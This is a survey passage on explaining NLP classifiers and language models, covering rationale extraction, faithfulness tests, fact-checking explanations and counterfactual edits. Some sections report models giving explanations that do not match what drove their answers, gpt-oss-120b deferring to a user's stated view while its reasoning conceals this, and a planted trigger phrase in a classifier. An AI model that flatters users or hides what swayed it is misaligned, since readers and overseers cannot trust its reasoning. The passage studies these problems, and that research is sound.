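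### Seven datasets with human rationales

Beer reviews were an easy test because a review usually covers each aspect in one sentence. ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues, collects seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each label. Agreement in the table is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Agreement between people |
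|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is an answer correct, given a passage? | 303 | 0.73 |
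| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 16 | 0.74 |

The human rationales are enough to justify the label but may leave out other evidence. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore asked annotators to mark all the evidence in at least part of the test set.

One ERASER metric counts a selected span as a match if its overlap with a human span is more than half of their union. If a person marks "thick creamy head" and the model selects "a thick creamy head", the overlap is three tokens and the union is four, so the ratio is 0.75 and the span counts as a match. Token F1 instead combines precision (3/4 here) and recall (3/3) into a score of 0.86.

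DeYoung and colleagues applied their comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests only to word-score methods. They considered select-then-predict models faithful by construction and measured only their agreement with people. But that guarantee covers only the predictor, and the benchmark doesn't examine why the selector chose its words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, a 2025 paper on training such models with gradients, still describes the original design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

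The results also show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its rationales. Lei and colleagues' design scored 0.718 on FEVER when trained without human rationales, but its token F1 was zero. Training on human rationales raised token F1 to 0.234 and left the classification score almost unchanged at 0.719. On MultiRC, token F1 rose from zero to 0.456, while the classification score rose only from 0.648 to 0.655. A much simpler pipeline did best on FEVER, with a classification score of 0.877 and a token F1 of 0.812. It trained one BERT model to pick out the sentences that people had marked and another to classify from those sentences.

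Sufficiency may not be a good guide to a rationale's value either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that rationales with good sufficiency scores were not the ones that improved a classifier when it learned from them. The paper concludes that sufficiency captures how the rest of the text affects the prediction.

### FRESH: training the two parts separately

If the selector and predictor learn together, they can develop a code together. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated their training, mainly to avoid the instability of REINFORCE. Their method is called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding):

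1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute word scores for it, for example from attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken span with the highest total score, up to a fixed length. A separate network can also learn to make this selection.
3. Train a new classifier that sees only the selected text.

The word scores in step 1 do not have to represent the first classifier faithfully, because the new classifier receives only the words selected using those scores.

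The table shows F1 scores for the best version of each method. The percentage is the share of the text in the rationale.

| Dataset | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

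The comparison slightly favours FRESH, which had four versions to choose from while the older design had two. FRESH's stability is more impressive. Over five random seeds on SST, the best version of the older design scored from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Bastings and colleagues' method did worse than both on the four datasets where Jain and colleagues reported it. On long reviews, FRESH scored almost as well as a classifier using the full text. On SST's short sentences, it scored 0.81 compared with 0.90 for the full text, which is nearly double the error.

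Jain and colleagues also asked people to predict the correct label from the rationale alone, using 100 texts from each of two datasets. On film reviews, participants were right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans and 88% with rationales from the older design. They were right 84% of the time even with a random span of the same length, because almost any third of a film review reveals the writer's opinion. On MultiRC, accuracy was 69% with FRESH's spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with human rationales. Participants found unbroken spans easier to read than scattered words. Because they predicted the correct label, the study measured whether the rationales were informative to people, not whether people could predict the classifier's mistakes.

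FRESH makes it less likely that the two models will develop a shared code, but the choice of words can still reveal a decision because the first classifier, whose word scores determine the rationale, has read the full text and learned the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg guessed FRESH's decisions from the positions of the selected words. They were right 54.2% of the time on film reviews, much closer to chance than the 69.1% for the older design, and 35.4% of the time on news topics, where chance is 25%.

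Jain and colleagues concede that FRESH does not readily explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor used it. Explaining the selection would require explaining the selector, which is itself a neural network that reads the whole text. In the film review about Iran, the important question would be why the selector chose "disappointed", and FRESH's guarantee does not cover that.

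### Spurious links in clean data

Researchers have known since 2019 that the two networks can learn a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain it as a sampling problem. A full stop is independent of the label in the data, but the two can be strongly related in the rationales that a particular selector produces. Cleaning the dataset can't prevent the problem because the selector creates the relationship. They show a positive beer review for which Lei and colleagues' design selected only ".", though they admit they cherry-picked it.

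In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had a selector, trained without the labels, choose 10% of each text. Nothing in its training rewarded encoding the label in its choices. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of spurious correlations. However, the first predictor did much worse on validation reviews, so it may have memorized its training examples.

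Their attack is better evidence. They train a third network, the attacker, to select words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker only has to select one from a negative review, but many negative reviews will contain nothing it can use if the predictor responds to real praise. Attacks on the original design succeeded very often. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability when given the attacker's selection, and the success rate fell to around 50%.

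Real reviews often mix praise and complaints, so the attacker might find honest praise in a negative review and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this could go. If praise appears in a share p of positive reviews and a share q of negative ones, and the attacker always finds it, the predictor's confidence that praise means "positive" settles at:

confidence = 1 − q / (2p + 2q)

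With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, this is 0.875. Even if praise were equally common in both kinds of review, the value would be 0.75, so the predictor would still classify praise correctly.

The attacker improved the overlap between the original design's rationales and human ones in all nine beer-review comparisons. With rationales of about 10% of the text, token F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 (on a scale of 100) for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. On reviews of hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. A classifier can thus be right almost every time even when its rationales are ones people would mostly reject. All the text experiments used a single random seed, which is a weakness because results from this family of methods vary so much between seeds.

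Stronger networks do not seem to fix the problem, and a more powerful predictor can also recognize subtler codes. With BERT in place of a small recurrent network, the original design's token F1 for appearance was only 20.0. This is not strictly comparable with the recurrent network's result, because it comes from an earlier paper and an experiment without the penalty for broken phrases.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses distillation, in which one model learns from another, and penalizes the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target. If the target is 10 words, selecting either 14 or 6 adds a penalty of 16. Lei and colleagues' penalty always favours fewer words, which may be one reason their selector sometimes keeps nothing. A target length prevents an empty rationale, but the selector can still use the ten words as a code.

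### Rationales for court decisions and from language models

Rationales can also be extracted from existing, ordinary classifiers. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) searches for a mask that keeps a compact part of the text, in consecutive fragments, that is enough for the classification. However, this approach loses the guarantee that the rest of the text had no influence.

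*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tried a method of this kind, MaRC, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier predicted whether the court had found a violation. MaRC originally searched for evidence for the correct label, but the 2026 study searched for evidence for the predicted label, since nobody knows the correct one when a classifier is in use. The legal experts disagreed with the rationales, which shows that the rationales were implausible as legal reasons, but not whether the method failed or the classifier really relied on passages that no lawyer would cite.

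Large language models can produce rationales on request. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to give a label and quote the words that justified it. They tested the model with two worked examples in the prompt, and also after fine-tuning it on the labels. The table shows the token F1 of its rationales against human rationales.

| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Original design with attacker, about 10% of text |
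|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

Neither approach is clearly better, and current language models would probably do much better than this one. Some errors were basic, such as when Llama was asked about a beer's appearance and quoted praise for its "nice bitter dry aftertaste". On two of the hotel datasets, about half of the fine-tuned model's answers contained no explicit label, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy.

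A better language model would quote more sensible passages, but it would still read the whole text before choosing the label. The quotation is therefore an explanation the model generates, and words outside it could also have affected the label. If a separate classifier received only the quotation, those other words could not affect its label directly. However, the language model would still select the quotation after reading the whole text, and it could select "disappointed" because of "Iran".

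## Written explanations in automated fact-checking

A model that generates text can write out its reasons rather than copy them from the input. In automated fact-checking, the explanation is usually a short paragraph on why the evidence supports or refutes a claim.

The format became established in text classification with e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset in which Camburu and colleagues added human-written explanations to SNLI's sentence pairs. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), the team trained models to write an explanation before choosing a label, much as many language models now reason step by step before answering. In 2019, Camburu and colleagues showed that a trivial change to the input could lead a model to write two explanations that directly contradicted each other.

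The order in which a system produces the label and the explanation limits what the explanation can tell us about the label. If a model generates the explanation first, that text is part of its input when it predicts the label, so the explanation can influence the label. If one model predicts the label and another then explains it, the explanation had no influence, and the second model may produce a justification for any label it receives. Many systems instead have one model generate both in a single output. The label and the explanation then come from the same network, but not necessarily from the same computation.

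### What a sentence can express

A written explanation can describe something missing from a text, which highlights cannot do because they only mark words that are there. In an example from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model treated a question about the Office of Eastern Medicine as unanswerable. Its explanation was that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine.

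A sentence can also describe a conflict between two passages. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The verdict was "false", and the written explanation was that the claim misrepresents a quotation. The original quotation was about poorly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Highlighting both passages would leave the reader to work out the conflict.

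An explanation can even draw on information outside the text. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations based on who made a claim and how accurate that person's earlier statements had been.

This freedom is also the main worry, because a fluent paragraph may have little to do with what drove the verdict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve, although the principle it had stated would again have led it to continue.

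### Inserting a word to catch an omission

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) test whether a model's written explanation reflects the reason for its label. They insert a word that changes the label, then check whether the new explanation mentions that word. In an invented example, a model finds that the evidence supports the claim "Aspirin lowers the risk of stroke", but changes its verdict to "refuted" when "suddenly" is inserted before "lowers". An explanation that discusses only clinical trials would fail the test because it doesn't mention "suddenly".

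A model could always pass the word-insertion test by copying its whole input into its explanation. Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore use a measure that gives no credit for mentioning every word. They correlate how much each inserted word changes the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions that word.

Both versions use only the model's outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that such tests measure self-consistency, the agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour, rather than the computation that produced the label. A model's explanations might agree with its behaviour without describing how it reaches its labels.

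One reply is that failing the test is still informative, because an explanation that omits a decisive word is incomplete, whatever happened inside the network. Passing proves much less. Mayne and colleagues go further and define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will respond to related inputs. They compare this with LIME and SHAP, which also try to approximate a model's outputs with something simpler. By this definition, consistency across inputs is most of what a reader needs.

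Random insertions have been criticized for producing irrelevant or unnatural texts, and masking has drawn a similar objection. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, and that its outputs vary between runs, so a single explanation is not enough to determine whether the model explains itself faithfully.

### CLUE: explaining doubt through conflicting passages

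Most written explanations in fact-checking justify a verdict, but CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations) is meant to explain why the model is uncertain about it. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, argue that a figure such as 73% confidence does not help a fact-checker resolve a disagreement between sources. The fact-checker can use a description of the disagreement to decide what to look into.

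CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

uncertainty = −sum over the labels of [P(label) × log P(label)]

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94. The maximum, with three equal probabilities, is 1.10. The rest of the procedure is:

1. Find linked passages with the attention scores and Louvain algorithm used for span pairs. CLUE compares the claim with each piece of evidence and also compares the pieces of evidence with each other.
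2. Have a language model label each pair of passages as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. Put the three strongest pairs into a prompt with three worked examples, and have the fact-checking model state its verdict and then explain how the pairs affect its certainty.

The comparison between pieces of evidence could supply the link missing from the span pairs for the Rodney King claim. A second version of CLUE adds attention steering. While the model writes, the program multiplies by 0.01 the attention that 100 selected heads give to words outside the three pairs, then rescales the weights.

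Two steps weaken the connection between the explanation and the model. In the main experiments, GPT-4o labelled the pairs, so the fact-checking model may not have treated a pair labelled "disagreeing" as a disagreement. Using the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B for this step made the explanations only slightly worse. The attention scores also identify passages that matter for the verdict, not for the uncertainty. No step removes a pair to check whether the uncertainty falls, so the model's account of how each pair raised or lowered it is untested.

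### Weak correlations and a two-thirds baseline

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 examples each from HealthVer, which contains health claims, and DRUID, which contains claims from fact-checking websites. The baseline was a prompt that asked for conflicting or supporting passages without supplying any. To measure faithfulness, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs and recorded how much each one changed the entropy:

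correlation = (average change for mentioned words − average change for other words) / standard deviation × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

Suppose four insertions change the entropy by 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the explanations mention only the first two. The average change is 0.3 for the mentioned insertions and 0.2 for the others. The standard deviation of all four changes is 0.112, so the correlation is (0.1 / 0.112) × 0.5 = 0.45. The real correlations were much lower.

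| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than uninfluential ones. CLUE reversed this in all six cases, and with steering, four of the six correlations were statistically significant. But even the highest correlation, 0.102, means mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in how much the insertions mattered.

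The models also followed their instructions loosely. The best coverage came from Qwen with steering on HealthVer, where its explanations covered 44% of the pairs in the prompt, but 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not in the prompt. CLUE did make the explanations fit the verdicts better. On DRUID, a separate language-inference model classified Qwen's explanation as implying its verdict 60% of the time with the plain prompt, and 77% to 78% with CLUE.

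For the human ratings, 12 people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. One explanation came from the plain prompt and one from each version of CLUE.

| Criterion | Plain prompt ranked first | Either version of CLUE ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.1% | 73.0% |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 72.2% |
| Consistency with the input | 29.0% | 72.1% |
| Non-redundancy | 25.2% | 76.2% |
| Overall quality | 32.5% | 67.8% |

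Sun and colleagues report that raters preferred CLUE about twice as often as the other method, but random rankings would also produce that ratio, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first almost exactly two thirds of the time for overall quality, and about five to ten percentage points more often for the other criteria. Agreement between the raters was moderate to low. They rated the version without steering slightly higher overall, although the version with steering did better on the faithfulness test.

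Sun also worked on G-TEx, a graph-guided method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2025. It starts with highlighted parts of the input that mattered for the prediction and uses a graph of them to guide the written explanation. Both methods are based on the idea that highlights are easier to test for faithfulness than prose, so prose based on them should be more faithful too. CLUE's low coverage suggests that using highlights doesn't guarantee this.

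### Readers who preferred the evidence

Warren and colleagues then studied how people use such explanations. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from DRUID, with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty below 50%. One group also saw uncertainty explanations from CLUE, another saw explanations of the verdict, and a control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

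Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers originally asked whether the claim was true, but in a pilot with five people, several concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
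|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Based the decision on the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The three groups made good decisions, meaning they used a correct prediction or did more research on a wrong one, 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time. The study was only large enough to detect medium effects, so it could have missed a small one, such as verdict explanations making people slightly more willing to accept any prediction.

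People in all three groups mostly used the evidence, even though the researchers had redesigned the task to favour the AI's output. The difference between how much they used the evidence and the explanation was statistically significant in every group except the one given uncertainty explanations. People who had an explanation opened fewer documents and decided about as well as those who didn't. They also rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the control sentence.

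The uncertainty explanations were sometimes hard to follow. According to the explanation for the windmill claim, "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, and this match lowered the AI's certainty. Fragments like this come from the Louvain algorithm. One participant found some of the explanations "very contradictory".

Evidence had some advantages in this study that it often lacks elsewhere. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues also removed the sources' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, so the study left out much of a fact-checker's job. Some participants still tried to guess a source's quality and took statistics as a good sign.

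### Explanations without evidence

Explanations made a large difference in an experiment by Gong and colleagues. In it, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true, without an AI verdict or evidence documents. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Content explanations discussed a claim's wording, such as emotional language, and social explanations discussed the speaker and the setting.

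| Explanation | Accuracy | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

The two studies probably differ in large part because participants in Warren and colleagues' study could check the documents, whereas these participants had only the explanation and what they already knew. Each explanation also argued that the claim was true or false, so people could improve just by believing it. Two explanations that agreed on the wrong answer would presumably also be persuasive.

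When the two explanations conflicted, people's judgements were not significantly more accurate than with no explanation. Yet people rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either explanation alone, even though each one alone led to better judgements. People's ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. A second experiment confirmed the benefit of agreement for both COVID-19 and political claims.

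### Predicting a model from its own explanations

A reader may also want to predict how a model will treat the next text, and simulatability is how well they can do so. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this, using 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of patients who may have heart disease. Each model classified a description and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the original model would classify a real case that differed from the first in at most two features.

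normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with measured gains between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The gain was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas like the one with the swerving car.

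To test whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model, the researchers replaced them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and it also fell slightly for the other families. This is the best reply so far to the self-consistency objection, because the models' own explanations contained something that the replacements did not. However, the replacements still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

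Hong and Roth compared several explanation formats with the same kind of test. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage and predicted the model's answer to another. The table shows how much each format raised the share of exact matches when the model was Llama-3-8B. MExGen selected the important words and sentences.

| Explanation given to GPT-5-mini | Change in points |
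|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 |
| MExGen's selection, rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 |

Quoting an important sentence helped far more than a fluent explanation written after the fact. The reasoning helped most, but it also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

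Written explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models. In the earlier paper *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. The same explanations improved language models' predictions much more. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

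Language models are also questionable stand-ins because they can often predict a classifier's labels without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's labels on texts, half of which it had misclassified, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with only the task description and the class names, apparently because they tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding word scores, concepts or written explanations changed their predictions very little. A small gain from an explanation may therefore mean that the explanation was poor, or that the language model solved the task itself and made little use of it.

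### Training models to disclose what swayed them

Models can also be trained to give explanations that help predict their behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict what the model does. Hase and Potts trained models in a similar way, using tasks that included a two-label version of SNLI. They added a cue to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Another model, the simulator, then read the original model's reasoning and predicted what its answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training rewarded the reasoning that led to correct predictions and penalized the rest.

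In one example, a user asked gpt-oss-120b whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but did not state that it had affected the answer. After training, the model still deferred to her and answered no, but its reasoning made this visible by first arguing for yes and then stating that the model would adjust its response to match her view.

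On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers from the reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. The improvement carried over to new cues of a similar kind. Training instead on varied changes to the questions, without cues, raised accuracy by only about two points, and the benefits of one kind of training did not transfer to the other.

Cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, were also difficult. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

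## Edits that change the verdict: MiCE and a tool for rewording toxic comments

Someone whose comment has been flagged as toxic probably wants to know what to write instead. A counterfactual edit shows them a slightly changed version of the comment that gets a different label. Highlighted words don't tell them what to write, and a paragraph justifying the verdict may not either. Here the edit is itself the explanation, though researchers also use edits to test written explanations.

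Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, argue that edits suit the way people explain things. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on it. Suppose the question is where to find a clean pillowcase that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". Someone might ask why the answer isn't the bed, where a pillowcase would be in use, or the laundry hamper, where it would be dirty. The first explanation matches deleting "not" from the original question, and the second matches changing "clean" to "dirty". Word scores for "the drawer" would usually be the same for either alternative.

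### Filling in blanks to fit a label

MiCE leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the editor, to rewrite texts for it. The editor starts out as T5, a language model that can fill in blanks. Its training has three steps:

1. Use the classifier's gradients to find the words in a training text that matter most for its label.
2. Mask between 20% and 55% of the text, choosing the words with the largest gradients.
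3. Put the label in front of the masked text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

In this way, the editor learns which words go with which label. To explain a prediction, MiCE puts a different label in front of the text, normally the classifier's second choice, and looks for the smallest share of the text it has to mask to flip the label. A binary search between 0% and 55% starts in the middle, then tries a smaller share if the label flipped and a larger one if it didn't. The editor writes 15 versions at each of four shares, and the classifier labels them all. If no version gets the target label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and edits those, for up to three rounds.

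One of the test datasets was RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. In one passage, a letter writer promises to meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier answers that Ann will travel by train. MiCE changed the meeting place to "your home on foot" and replaced "our town" with "our house", and the classifier then answered "on foot".

The other two datasets were IMDB film reviews and Newsgroups, a set of forum posts sorted into six topics. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. Fluency compares how well a language model predicts the words of the edited and original texts. A score of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

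| Dataset | Labels flipped | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

Flipping the label was easier than keeping the edits small. An editor with no extra training flipped the label on 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the text. That share fell to 17%, mostly because the editor was given a label both in training and when it made the edits. With a label at only one of these stages, it still changed more than 32% of the text.

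Even 17% of a typical review is about 40 words, and some of the changes may be unnecessary. In one review, MiCE replaced the actor's name "Holden" with "Shakespeare" among many other changes, and a reader cannot tell which changes mattered. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE does not check whether part of an edit would have been enough to change the verdict. MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review.

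People can also write such edits, and did so for a set of restaurant reviews that researchers use to test concept explanations. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, at 0.179 for MiCE and 0.149 for people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. The people were trying to change the review's real sentiment, while MiCE only had to change the prediction.

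### A glowing review with a rating of 4/10

One IMDB review praised a film's "outstanding acting" and ended with a rating of 7/10. MiCE changed only the 7 to a 4, and the classifier's label went from positive to negative.

To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of a review. When the target label was negative, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" unusually often. When it was positive, MiCE removed "4/10" unusually often. The classifier seems to have learned to base its prediction on the score, at least sometimes regardless of the rest of the review. A developer could remove the scores from the training data and retrain the classifier, though Ross and colleagues did not try this.

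The same edit is useless to the reviewer, who liked the film and has no reason to give it a 4. A developer trying to learn about the model is looking for edits that flip the label for a silly reason. A writer who wants to change their text needs an edit that changes what the label is supposed to measure or, if the label was wrong to begin with, one that corrects it without changing the meaning. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between edits that explain a model, which have to flip the model's prediction, and edits that will serve as new training data, which have to flip the true label.

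Edits are more useful to a developer than any kind of highlighting in one respect, because they can add words. Ross and colleagues planted a flaw in a RACE classifier by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer in 10% of the training examples. The flawed classifier was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, so its test score didn't reveal the flaw. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits for it contained the planted phrase. The test would be more convincing with a figure for the normal classifier, because the editor also learns from the training data and might have picked up the phrase there.

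### Polyjuice: edits first, classifier second

MiCE searches only for edits that flip the label, so it never shows a change that should have changed the label but didn't. Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) instead produces many varied edits without consulting any classifier. The user then runs a classifier on them and picks out the interesting ones. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the edits explain a model only because of this second step.

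Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity, and can mark where in the sentence to make it. Polyjuice turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids", "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one".

Wu and colleagues used it on a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. One question asked how to help a friend "experiencing serious depression", and the other how to help a friend "who is in depression". The classifier was 98.2% confident that they were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, yet changing it to "woman" flipped the label. "In depression" had a high score, but changing it to "suicidal" did not change the label.

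Wu and colleagues then tested whether people learn anything new from such edits. Thirteen graduate students who knew about explanation methods saw a prediction with its SHAP scores and tried out about six edits of their own. They then predicted the classifier's label for Polyjuice edits that the researchers had selected because the results contradicted the SHAP scores. The students were wrong about 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most of their own edits had changed the words with the highest scores, so they had learned little about the rest of the sentence.

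A high error rate is to be expected, since the selection favoured surprising cases. But the result does show that these students still had large gaps in their knowledge after seeing SHAP scores and experimenting for a few minutes. Wu and colleagues did not test whether seeing the surprising edits would have helped the students predict other cases.

Varied edits can also show how often a classifier repeats an odd behaviour. Polyjuice added negation to hypotheses that a natural language inference classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to contradiction about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of these label changes are correct, but many are not. A developer could respond by adding labelled examples with "no" to the training data.

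### RECAST: suggestions for a flagged comment

RECAST is a tool for writers rather than developers. Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) designed it after surveying 100 social media users. Among those who had had a post removed, 52% said they often or always got feedback when a human moderator removed it, compared with 36% when an automated system did.

The tool looks like a spellchecker. A bar at the top shows a BERT classifier's probability, from 0 to 100, that the comment is toxic, and it updates as the user types. Underlines show how much attention the classifier gives each word. A yellow highlight marks a word that has suggested replacements. In an earlier paper, also called *RECAST* (2020), the score falls when "nonsensical" replaces "idiotic".

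To find replacements, RECAST collects the 10 words closest in meaning to the original and the 20 words that a language model ranks as most likely in that position. It drops any word that is likely to count as toxic itself and any word that does not lower the whole comment's toxicity score. The writer then chooses from the remaining words.

In the first study, 50 people edited four toxic comments from Wikipedia and Twitter without the tool and then four more with it. Afterwards, 78% agreed that the tool was easy to use, 70% that it helped reduce toxicity, and 80% that it helped them understand how the classifier labels comments.

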